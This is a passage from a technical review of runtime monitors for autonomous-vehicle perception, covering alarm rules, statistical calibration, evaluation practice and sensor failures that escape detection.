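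Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks use radar. The detection networks commonly propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. False radar points therefore do little harm, but accurate ones probably can't do much to correct a blurred image.

The fused output is a poor reference for identifying faults. If blur shifts the camera's estimate and the fused output shifts with it, the radar appears to be the outlier.

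The dominant sensor varies between systems and tasks. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests in which one sensor's data arrived late. Delaying the LiDAR by a single frame reduced the average precision of 3D detection by up to 88.5 per cent. Tracking was more sensitive to the camera, and delaying the camera by three frames reduced a standard tracking score by 73 per cent. Delayed data still changes smoothly from frame to frame, so comparing a sensor's data with its own past might reveal the delay only when it begins or ends.

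### How a faulty sensor corrupts the prediction

A prediction based on past frames stops being independent of a sensor once that sensor's errors enter it. Suppose a tracker uses only the camera and moves its estimate one fifth of the way towards each new camera measurement. The camera then develops a constant error of 2 metres, while the radar remains correct. If there are no other errors, the two sensors differ from the prediction as follows.

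| Frame after the fault begins | Camera's difference from prediction | Radar's difference from prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2.0 m | 0.0 m |
| **3** | 1.3 m | 0.7 m |
| **5** | 0.8 m | 1.2 m |
| **10** | 0.3 m | 1.7 m |

The monitor can correctly identify the camera as the faulty sensor in the first few frames. By the fifth frame, less than half a second later at ten frames per second, the radar looks faulty instead. If the tracker used both sensors equally, its prediction would settle halfway between their readings, and the monitor could no longer use it to tell which sensor was faulty.

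A slow drift is even harder to catch. If the camera's error grows by 2 centimetres per frame, the same tracker follows it so closely that the camera never differs from the prediction by more than 10 centimetres. After 100 frames, both the camera and the prediction are wrong by about 2 metres. SatSleuth warns of the same problem in satellite navigation, where a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates over time, can miss slow drifts.

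One remedy is to keep a separate history of each sensor's readings and record when they jump. In the example, the camera's history would show a sudden change of 2 metres and the radar's would not. This method would still miss a slow drift, which leaves no jump in either history.

Another remedy is to stop updating the prediction when the sensors begin to disagree. Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, use this idea in a simulated factory where workers walk among robot arms. A camera system and radio tags both track the workers. A monitor treats a worker's position as reliable if the two estimates have stayed within 5 centimetres of each other for half a second. When they haven't, it calculates how far the worker could have walked since the last position on which they agreed, without determining which system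 is wrong. If the worker could have entered a robot's safety zone, the robot stops.

This prevents new errors from entering the prediction, but the prediction becomes less useful with time. Someone who can walk at 2 metres per second could be up to 2 metres away after one second and up to 10 metres away after five. The prediction is also only reliable if the two systems were correct when they last agreed. The simulation gave the radio system random errors, so it doesn't show what would happen if both systems drifted together.

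### Evidence from monitors that use both signals

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, combined a LiDAR check with a check on how objects move. The LiDAR check divides the ground into cells and marks those containing points from obstacles as occupied. Every object on the perception system's list should cover at least one occupied cell, and every occupied cell should belong to a listed object. The motion check compares each object's position with a prediction, and also flags objects that turn impossibly fast or that accelerate or brake at more than 7 metres per second squared.

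In the CARLA simulator, the researchers added errors to the true list of objects. Each check caught errors that the other missed.

| Error added | LiDAR check | Motion check |
|---|---|---|
| **Object always placed too far away** | Over 90% found above 0.7 m | Not found |
| **Object misplaced in some frames** | About 90% found at a busy junction | Over 95% found above 0.4 m in one test |
| **Speed always wrong** | Not found | Found reliably above 6 m/s |
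| **Speed wrong in some frames** | Not found | Found reliably above 2 m/s |

If an object's reported position is always 2 metres too far away, the object still appears to move smoothly, so only the LiDAR check can detect the error. Only the motion check can detect speed errors, because the LiDAR check does not use speed. Reducing the LiDAR check's cells from 50 to 20 centimetres lowered the smallest offset it could reliably detect from 0.7 to 0.4 metres. The motion check found fewer position errors when they occurred in more of the frames, because frequent errors start to resemble a constant offset.

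Some dangerous errors escaped both checks. Buerkle and colleagues consider a speed error of about 3 metres per second large enough to matter, but the motion check reliably detected constant errors only when they were twice that large. In a tenth of a second, an error of 3 metres per second changes the predicted position by only 30 centimetres. The LiDAR check also can't reliably detect errors that place objects too close to the car, which the researchers consider less dangerous because the car would drive more cautiously.

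The LiDAR check raised no false alarms until random position errors reached about 0.3 metres, and the motion check's false alarm rate stayed below 0.5 per cent. On real LiDAR data from nuScenes, the LiDAR check's recall for constant position errors levelled off at about 90 per cent, mainly because other objects blocked the laser's view.

These results show that the two checks complement each other, but the test was easier than real driving. The errors were artificial changes to a perfect list of objects. A real detector tends to fail when objects are distant or partly hidden, which is also when a LiDAR check has the least data. The monitor also treats the LiDAR as correct, so it can identify errors in the list but not a faulty LiDAR.

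*AD$^2$* (2026) describes a single network that uses both kinds of inconsistency to detect deliberately manipulated camera images. From three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments, it learns what normal consistency between cameras and over time looks like. Such a network's score can't show how much each signal contributes. Measuring this would require training one version on images from a single moment and another on images from a single camera. The cameras are also all of the same kind, so glare or darkness could affect them together.

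A fair comparison would test each signal alone and both together on the same faults, at the same false alarm rate. Suppose each signal wrongly flags 5 per cent of fault-free frames, independently of the other. A monitor that flags a frame when either signal does would wrongly flag 9.75 per cent of them. It would almost certainly catch more faults than either signal alone, but part of that gain would come from raising more alarms.

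## Turning a noisy signal into an alarm

If every flagged frame raised an alarm, even a monitor that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of failure-free frames would be unusable. At 10 frames per second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the monitor would raise 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. TRIM's rate is far worse, as it wrongly flags 75.9 per cent of failure-free frames when set to catch 95 per cent of failures.

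The simplest remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If the flags were independent, three false ones in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, which would give about one false alarm every 28 hours. Waiting for the third flag also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time.

### Why false flags come in clusters

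Consecutive frames are not independent, because they show almost the same scene. *The missing link* (2021), which describes how to build a safety case for perception, contrasts two causes of misplaced objects. It treats errors from rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, while a reflective surface on an oncoming car keeps causing the same error.

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of 36,000 frames in which perception is sound, and each false flag has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The 360 false flags would then form about 72 clusters, averaging five frames each.

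| False alarms per hour | Independent flags | Clustered flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Any flagged frame** | About 360 | 72 |
| **Three in a row** | 0.04 | 46 |
| **Ten in a row** | Practically none | 10 |

When flags cluster, the three-in-a-row rule raises over 1,000 times as many false alarms as an estimate that assumes independent flags. Even the ten-in-a-row rule leaves about ten false alarms an hour, and it adds a delay of 0.9 seconds, or 27 metres at the same speed. Developers therefore need to count alarms on recorded drives instead of multiplying probabilities.

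A persistence rule also misses or delays some justified alarms. If a monitor flags 60 per cent of failed frames, independently of each other, a rule that requires three flags in a row raises the alarm within the first five frames of a failure only 39 per cent of the time. A rule that accepts any three flags in the last five frames would do so 68 per cent of the time. If false flags are also independent, it would cause about 0.2 false alarms an hour instead of 0.04.

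Ignoring very short failures may be reasonable. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of a car following another vehicle that it sometimes failed to detect. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions, but only up to a detection rate of about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

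### Moving averages and cumulative sums

Persistence rules treat a score just above the threshold the same as an extreme one. A moving average takes the size of each score into account. For example, an exponentially weighted average might add 30 per cent of the new score to 70 per cent of the previous average. This smooths out noise, but one extreme score can keep the average high for several frames.

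The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up only the part of each score that exceeds a set allowance. The software first standardises the score by subtracting its normal value and dividing by its normal spread. With z as the standardised score and k as the allowance, the sum C after frame t is

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. This example uses k = 1 and h = 5.

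| Frame | Score z | z − k | Sum C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **2** | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| **3** | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| **4** | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| **5** | 2.6 | 1.6 | 5.3 (alarm) |

A monitor that flagged only single scores above 3.5 would have missed this fault. Larger faults trigger the alarm sooner. Without noise, a fault that holds the score at 3 triggers it after three frames, and one that holds the score at 1.5 takes ten. A fault that never raises the score above 1 doesn't trigger the alarm.

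Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, compared several such rules on a small off-road robot. A network used camera images to estimate the risk that the robot's path would soon become dangerous. These scores warned of dangerous terrain rather than perception errors, but turning a noisy score into an alarm is the same problem in both cases. The test covered 142 hazards at five sites absent from the training data. Every rule used the same scores and aimed for ten false alarms an hour. One rule, the conformal martingale, is a sequential test based on how highly each new score ranks among normal ones.

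| Rule | Hazards detected, out of 142 | False alarms per hour, lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| **Conformal martingale** | 16 | 2.4 to 19.6 |
| **Sum over the last eight frames** | 26 | 5.7 to 14.7 |
| **Moving average** | 37 | 5.7 to 15.9 |
| **Single frame** | 53 | 0 to 17.8 |
| **Cumulative sum** | 85 | 7.3 to 12.9 |

The moving average did worse than single frames, so accumulating evidence doesn't always help. Kang and Seo attribute the cumulative sum's success to the choice of k. About 97 per cent of normal frames scored below k and added nothing, while real hazards raised the score slightly for several seconds. The comparison may favour the cumulative sum, because the researchers probably tuned the network while using it.

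The false alarm rates are also uncertain. The sites had between 9 and 74 minutes of normal driving, so the cumulative sum's rates are based on only two to ten alarms per site. Each threshold was set using the first two minutes of normal driving, when a rate of ten false alarms an hour would produce only a third of an alarm on average. The threshold was therefore, in effect, a level that the sum had not reached in those two minutes.

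The cumulative sum raised the alarm a median of 3.7 seconds after the path became unsafe, as judged by the annotators. Still, 64 of the 85 alarms came more than two seconds before the person intervened.

### Sequential tests based on e-processes

A monitor that checks for failure in every frame gives noise many chances to cross the threshold. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that allows for this. It resembles a series of bets that the system has failed, starting with a stake of 1:

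X(t) = X(t−1) × (1 + λ(t) × (ε − M(t)))

M measures quality from 0 to 1, ε is the lowest acceptable quality, and λ is the size of the bet, which the software must choose before measuring M. The stake X grows when M is below ε. The monitor raises an alarm when X reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm.

If the expected quality, given all earlier frames, never falls below ε, the bets can't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that X ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.1, at most 10 per cent of failure-free sequences cause an alarm, however often the monitor checks. This holds even if the frames aren't independent.

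*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) applies this test to KCF and SiamFC, two programs that follow one object through a video. KCF uses correlation filters, and SiamFC uses a neural network to search for the object's initial appearance. The researchers ran both repeatedly on 50 videos from each of four benchmarks, with slight random noise. They measured quality by comparing the tracker's box with a human-drawn one, and counted a failure when quality stayed below 0.55 for two seconds.

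The false alarm rate, defined here as the share of runs with an alarm before the failure, stayed below the 10 per cent limit in every test. It was between 6.1 and 8.2 per cent on OTB-100 and zero on GOT-10k. The delays below are averages for correct alarms, converted from frames to seconds. Each range covers both trackers and two methods of choosing λ.

| Benchmark | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|
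| **OTB-100** | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| **TrackingNet** | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| **GOT-10k** | 2.1 to 2.8 |
| **LaSOT** | 3.4 to 5.9 |

Monroy Muñoz and colleagues attribute the long delays on LaSOT to slow-moving objects, whose tracking quality degrades gradually. In the formula, X grows more slowly when quality drops less. If λ is 0.9, a drop in quality to 0.25 makes X grow by 27 per cent per frame and reach 10 after ten frames, while a drop to 0.50 makes it grow by only 4.5 per cent per frame and reach 10 after 53. A car at 50 km/h would travel 82 metres during the longest average delay.

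A car also has no human-drawn boxes to check its tracker against. The researchers tried measures based on the tracker's own confidence, but these were less stable. In a video of a sheep, the tracker drifted off the animal while one confidence measure stayed high, so the test based on it never raised an alarm.

Agreement between camera and LiDAR could serve as M, with a lower ε at long range, where more disagreement is normal. The guarantee would then cover false alarms about a drop in agreement, not false alarms about errors in perception. A limit of 10 per cent per sequence is also fairly loose, since it would allow up to 18 false alarms an hour if the test restarted every 20 seconds.

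### Choosing a threshold

All these rules need a threshold, and the best one depends on how often perception fails and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a dangerous failure occurs once in ten hours and missing it does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The total harm per hour, measured in false alarms, is as follows for three invented settings.

| Threshold | Failures caught (%) | False alarms per hour | Cost if a miss equals 100 false alarms | Cost if a miss equals 1,000 |
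|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 95 | 6 | 6.5 | 11 |
| **Medium** | 80 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| **High** | 50 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 50.1 |

The medium threshold is best in the first case and the low one in the second. How serious a false alarm is depends on how the car reacts and for how long. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), an analysis based on recorded motorway traffic, concentrates on missed objects. It sets false detections aside because, in that traffic, they would have noticeable consequences only if they lasted more than a second and caused persistent emergency braking.

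A single threshold rarely suits all distances. One set for objects 60 metres away, where sensors often disagree, will probably be too high at 10 metres. A developer could set thresholds that give the same false alarm rate in each range band, or accept more false alarms close to the car, where a miss leaves less time to react.

Fog may increase sensor disagreement because perception is failing more often. If the developer sets the fog threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of frames as in clear weather, the monitor will miss many of these failures. The developer should instead set the threshold using foggy frames in which the fused output was correct, and identifying those frames requires labels.

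### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from a limited number of examples and guarantees an error rate without assuming a particular distribution for the scores. For example, a developer might record the highest monitor score in each of 99 failure-free drives and use the 95th lowest as the threshold. If a new failure-free drive comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold.

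Ward and colleagues set their robot's thresholds in this way after smoothing the scores. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies during a robot's run and also limits false alarms per run. Both limits apply to whole runs, not to single frames or hours of operation. If each drive lasted one minute, a 5 per cent limit would allow up to three drives with false alarms per hour.

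The same idea can limit missed warnings if the calibration examples are dangerous situations. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built a system that warns a driver when another road user is likely to come too close. It warns unless the predicted safety score is higher than nearly all the scores from past dangerous situations. Guaranteeing at most 5 per cent missed warnings requires at least 20 dangerous examples, and the researchers recommend about 30. On nuScenes, with 50 to 70 such examples, the miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit and fewer than 1 per cent of safe situations caused a warning.

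The guarantee holds even when the score is useless. In a robot grasping test, Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised false alarms in 90 to 95 per cent of safe cases.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 10 per cent of dangerous situations occur in rain, a monitor could miss 23 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the rest, and still meet a 5 per cent limit. Luo and colleagues leave guarantees for specific conditions, such as rain, to future work.

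All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. Frames from a single drive don't satisfy it, so Luo and colleagues drew only one trajectory from each scene. A new city, a change of season or a worn sensor can also violate it. Suppose scores are normally distributed and 5 per cent of them exceed the alarm threshold in dry weather. If rain raises every score by one standard deviation without causing errors, the false alarm rate rises from 5 to 26 per cent.

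Tests often avoid this problem by drawing the calibration and test data from the same source. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes a monitor whose calibration and test scenarios were drawn at random from the same Waymo data. The paper suggests using more robust conformal methods when the region or weather changes.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that dependence between scores can make a conformal martingale raise false alarms when it monitors forecasting models. Each score covered 96 time steps, and successive scores shared 95 of them. In simulations without any harmful change, this overlap increased the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only scores 96 steps apart restored the false-alarm guarantee when the scoring model was fixed. Monitors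 that score overlapping windows of video frames could have the same problem, but spacing the windows that widely would delay their alarms.

A car that continually updates its alarm threshold from recent driving, to handle changing conditions, could come to treat a dirty sensor as normal. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect in a forecasting model. When they let the model adapt to new data, it absorbed a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors no longer revealed the change, while the errors of an unadapted copy stayed high.

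### Testing a monitor fairly

All frames from one scene should go into either the training set or the test set, because a random split lets the monitor train on near-copies of its test frames. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, split their data by scene or longer recording and also calculate uncertainty by resampling whole scenes. Treating frames as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. If results within a scene had a correlation of 0.3, the 6,019 frames in the 150 nuScenes validation scenes would provide about as much information as 470 independent frames.

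Researchers should also count events, since one dangerous situation can produce many flagged frames. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) groups consecutive false alarms into one event and compares monitors at 0.5, 1 or 2 false-alarm events per minute. The paper notes that 50 minutes of nuScenes validation driving is too short to measure a rate of one an hour. Even showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one an hour would take three hours of failure-free driving without a false alarm.

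The false alarm rate can change considerably with the unit counted. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), one alarm threshold gives a false alarm rate of 5.3 per cent for short intervals but 10.0 per cent for the longer windows that contain them, and neither figure is a rate per hour.

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reserves a reaction period before each failure and counts the failure as predicted only if the alarm comes before that period. With a false alarm rate of 2.3 per cent per window, the monitor in the driver takeover study predicted 33 per cent of takeovers, but only 20 per cent at least a second ahead. In *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting switches between automated and manual driving, the best models caught between 2 and 28 per cent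 of switches at one false alarm an hour, depending on the task.

The clearest test of a monitor is to run the same scenarios with and without it, as Ferreira and colleagues recommend. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues did this in the CARLA simulator in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars in 53 runs, most of them with artificial image faults. The monitor checked image contrast and the consistency of detections between frames, and any alarm stopped the car.

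The monitor flagged about 76 per cent of the frames with detection errors and wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the others. These per-frame results looked good, but the monitor prevented only half of the collisions with the pedestrian, which occurred in 15 per cent of the runs without it. It also reduced the car's driving time by 80 percentage points. The reduction would probably be smaller for a real car, because a single alarm ended the journey in the simulation. Still, the result shows how much a 9 per cent false alarm rate can reduce driving time over a run of 220 frames.

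Many perception errors have no effect on driving, so a test should give more weight to those that affect the planned path. Pham Cong and Luong ran the same detector at low and high image resolution and fed both results to a simple braking controller. Changing the resolution altered the controller's loss, a measure of how badly it braked, in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames. A monitor could therefore catch most differences between the two outputs and still miss every one that changed the loss. Their measure covers one decision at a time, so it can't show the effect of an error that lasts several seconds. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a detection score that separates safe misses from unsafe ones.

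The test faults should include natural ones, such as dirt, spray and low sun, as well as synthetic ones. Synthetic faults have an exact start time, which makes delay easy to measure, but they may be more abrupt or uniform than real faults. Some fault types should be left out of both training and threshold selection, as three of the five were in Chen and colleagues' camera–LiDAR test. Otherwise, a monitor may only have learned to recognise the researchers' own image filters. The test should also include a simple monitor that uses the system's outputs and the vehicle's state, to show whether the new signal adds anything.

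Unfamiliar failures may limit a monitor more than the choice of threshold does. At the three sites where a person drove Kang and Seo's robot by remote control, detection levelled off at about 60 per cent of hazards, and lowering the threshold further only added false alarms. The researchers suggest that the remaining hazards were of kinds that rarely occurred in training.

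## Failures that leave both signals quiet

A monitor can't detect a perception error at any threshold if its score stays normal. Disagreement stays low if the sensors make the same error, and instability stays low if the error doesn't change.

### Weather that affects every sensor

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes several channels fail together. Fog scatters both visible light and laser pulses, and one splash of mud can cover a camera lens and a LiDAR window.

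Such a failure can leave the number of disagreements unchanged. Suppose the camera and LiDAR detectors each miss 5 per cent of objects in clear air and 95 per cent in dense fog, and that their misses are independent within each condition. Out of 400 objects, they would find:

| Found by | Clear air | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| **Both detectors** | 361 | 1 |
| **Only one detector** | 38 | 38 |
| **Neither detector** | 1 | 361 |

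A monitor that counts disagreements per frame would register nothing unusual in the fog, although the car can detect very little. Dividing the disagreements by the number of reported objects would work better, because that share rises from 9.5 to 97 per cent. But if the only object is a pedestrian whom both detectors miss, both counts are zero and the share is undefined. The monitor then needs evidence of the fog itself, such as a drop in laser returns from the road surface.

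Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a dataset recorded on real roads, often in bad weather, by how much of the camera image the weather hid. The image was clear in 21 sequences and partly hidden in 28. In the other nine, snow, rain or fog hid the whole image and may have degraded the LiDAR and radar data too.

*RADE-Net* (2026) compares detectors on the same dataset. The table shows their average precision for cars.

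| Detector | Sensors | Normal | Fog | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TED-S** | LiDAR | 74.3 | 45.7 | 36.7 |
| **TED-M** | Camera and LiDAR | 77.2 | 47.4 | 36.3 |
| **MixedFusion** | Camera and LiDAR | 84.5 | 53.3 | 44.9 |
| **DPFT** | Camera and radar | 55.7 | 63.1 | 50.5 |
| **RTNH** | Radar | 49.9 | 52.8 | 44.5 |

TED-M is a version of the TED-S detector that adds a camera to the LiDAR. The camera raised precision by 2.9 points in normal weather but lowered it slightly in heavy snow, so it probably recovered few of the cars that the LiDAR missed. The sequences differ in more than weather, since both radar systems did better in fog than in normal conditions. Still, radar alone lost only about 5 points in heavy snow, while LiDAR alone lost almost 38, so radar seems the most useful check on the other two sensors in such weather.

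These figures measure accuracy, not how often two separate detectors missed the same car. A failing camera network may also report false objects instead of an empty list. In *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026), a camera-based system that had not been trained on fog or light snow had an F1 score of 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and over 90 per cent of what it reported was false. A comparison with radar, whose F1 score stayed above 0.44, would have revealed many conflicts.

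Simulated corruption gives similar results. *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (2024) reports that one fused detector's average precision for cars fell from 78 to 41 in heavy artificial snow. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, tested six camera–LiDAR detectors on corrupted nuScenes data. Accuracy fell only slightly when the detectors lost some cameras or some laser echoes, but substantially when they lost both at once. Accuracy also changed little as fog reduced visibility from 300 to 150 metres, but dropped sharply at 50 metres. Thresholds set in light fog may therefore be of little use in dense fog.

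*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) points out that weather in CARLA mainly affects the camera, while the simulated LiDAR and radar remain close to ideal. Testing a monitor in CARLA's fog therefore exposes it to a conflict between camera and LiDAR that real fog might not produce. The protocol in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) is more demanding because fog, rain, snow and sun glare all corrupt both the camera and the LiDAR, and only darkness leaves the LiDAR unaffected.

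Separate hardware doesn't remove the problem. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes a design for freight trains with two detection channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. Bad weather remains a common cause that the design cannot avoid.

A direct estimate of image quality could still warn of blocked cameras. Park and colleagues train a small network to predict how reliable each part of the image is. During training, they compare camera features with LiDAR and radar features from the same place. The similarity should be high for clear images and low for completely hidden ones. On the road, the network needs only the camera features. It is meant to stop bad image regions from harming fusion, but low predicted reliability across the whole image could also trigger an alarm, even when all the detection lists agree.

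### Errors that separate designs share

Two detectors can also fail together in perfect weather because the same cases are difficult for both. Software engineers encountered this problem long before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, several people each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the versions' outputs. The method improves reliability most if the versions fail independently.

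Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

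The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared errors came from similar gaps in understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer when numerical precision is limited. At least two programmers missed one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first failed in all 37 cases where the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, leading different people to make mistakes in the same places.

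The factor of ten doesn't apply to a car, because the programs all received identical data, whereas a camera and a LiDAR measure different properties of the scene. The explanation probably still applies, since a half-hidden pedestrian is difficult for almost any detector. It would fit the nuScenes results, where the two detectors missed the same 31 per cent of objects, compared with the 21 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

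Knight and Leveson also criticise earlier experiments that accepted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. A developer who tests a camera detector against a LiDAR detector without labels makes the same assumption.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion was only that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, and they did not reject it. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

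*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* describes the same tendency in neural networks that classify small images, such as handwritten characters. Even when the networks had separate training data, designs and training, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. If two networks each made an error in 1 per cent of cases, both would be wrong in about 0.6 per cent of cases at that correlation, compared with 0.01 per cent if their errors were independent. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but did not make the errors independent. These are toy problems, so 0.60 is not an estimate for road scenes.

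Camera and LiDAR detectors often learn from the same human-drawn boxes, which could make them more likely to miss the same objects. If annotators leave out overturned trailers, both networks learn to treat them as background, even though each sensor records them clearly. If the test labels have the same gap, the miss doesn't lower either detector's score. There seems to be no published measurement of how many joint misses arise this way. A LiDAR obstacle check with no learned parts, like the one in *Perception Simplex*, doesn't depend on those labels and could still detect an overturned trailer.

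A single fused network creates another kind of false agreement. Many systems use one bird's-eye-view map of features to detect objects, draw lanes and find free space. If a blurred camera image corrupts the map, the object detector may miss a pedestrian while the free-space output shows clear road in the same place, so the two outputs agree because they share an error. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, camera blur did far more damage than radar faults, which suggests that one sensor can dominate such a map. A monitor should therefore compare outputs from separate sensors and networks.

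### Errors that don't change

Temporal checks detect change, so they miss an error that is present from the start of the comparison and stays constant. They also miss an error that grows too slowly to show up between frames.

| Failure | Why the output looks stable | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| **Object missed in every frame** | No track exists that could flicker or jump | Search for laser points above the road that no detection explains |
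| **Object given the wrong class in every frame** | Its class never switches | Test whether its size and movement fit the class |
| **Frozen image** | The detector receives the same input again and again | Look for identical frames, or compare image motion with wheel speed |
| **Slow calibration drift** | Each frame differs from the last by a tiny amount | Compare long-term averages with a fixed reference |

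Checking an object's class against its movement is useful because the two come from different evidence. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* describes PercepGuard, a defence that flags objects whose tracks don't fit their class labels. If a detector steadily labelled a pedestrian as a parked car, her sideways movement wouldn't fit the label. The check would be much less useful for telling apart classes that move alike, such as cyclists and riders of slow mopeds.

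To catch a frozen image, the monitor needs an alarm for too little change. Sensor noise means that two successive exposures from a working camera almost never match pixel for pixel, so an exact match is suspicious even when the car is stopped. While the car is moving, the monitor can also test whether the image shifts as expected from the wheel speed. Comparing the camera with the LiDAR may take longer to reveal the fault, especially on an empty road where neither detector finds any objects.

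Possenti and colleagues include frozen frames in their fault injection toolkit, which adds artificial faults to recorded data. When a camera's driver software crashes, the last good image repeats, while a similar crash in the LiDAR or radar produces empty data. Empty data is easier to detect because even a deserted street normally returns some echoes. The toolkit processes each sensor's data independently, so a developer who wants to simulate a common cause, such as fog, must schedule it for every sensor.

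Calibration drift can be far too small to detect between frames. If a camera turns by one degree over 100 hours of driving, the total shift at 50 metres is 87 centimetres, but at ten frames per second the shift per frame is only about 0.00025 millimetres. Possenti and colleagues consider gradual drift especially treacherous because the system keeps running while its sensors lose alignment.

Averaging over many objects can make the drift visible. If the sideways difference between matched camera and LiDAR detections has a spread of 30 centimetres, the average of 10,000 independent differences has a spread of only 3 millimetres, while a rotation of 0.1 degrees shifts objects 50 metres away by almost 9 centimetres. The monitor would need to compare objects at similar distances and use the last verified calibration as its reference, not recent drives.

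Even a long-term average misses drift that moves both sensors together, for example when a shared mounting bracket bends. Temperature can also affect more than one sensor, and Possenti and colleagues list heat-related calibration drift for both LiDAR and radar. To detect a shared rotation, the monitor needs a reference outside the pair, such as the car's direction of travel. *FlowCalib*, for example, tests for LiDAR rotation relative to the vehicle.

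### Matching timestamps, different moments

When software pairs camera images with LiDAR scans by timestamp, a wrong clock or a new timestamp on old data can let a pair pass the timestamp test even though the sensors recorded the scene at different times.

The resulting errors can be severe. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* delayed the LiDAR data by one frame and measured the average precision of two fused detectors.

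| Detector and dataset | Object | No delay | LiDAR one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MVXNet, KITTI** | Car | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| | Pedestrian | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| | Cyclist | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| **BEVFusion, nuScenes** | Car | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| | Pedestrian | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| | Motorcycle | 75.9 | 46.6 |

Delaying the camera alone hardly affected MVXNet and reduced BEVFusion's precision for cars by only 7.4 per cent. When both sensors were one frame late, they agreed with each other but showed where the cars had been one frame earlier, and BEVFusion's precision for cars fell to 9.6.

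In tracking, by contrast, a standard score for cars on KITTI fell by only 1.4 per cent when both sensors were five frames late. Five frames on KITTI last half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. When the delays varied randomly, the score fell by 60.5 per cent. It apparently depended more on the sensors being synchronised than on the data being current.

The researchers also delayed LiDAR data in a simulator running Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

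Liu and colleagues found a milder effect when they froze random frames in nuScenes recordings. Accuracy stayed roughly stable when each frame had a 20 or 40 per cent chance of being frozen, but dropped sharply at 60 per cent. An intermittent timing fault may do little harm on average because it leaves many frames untouched, whereas a constant delay affects every frame and can disable a detector.

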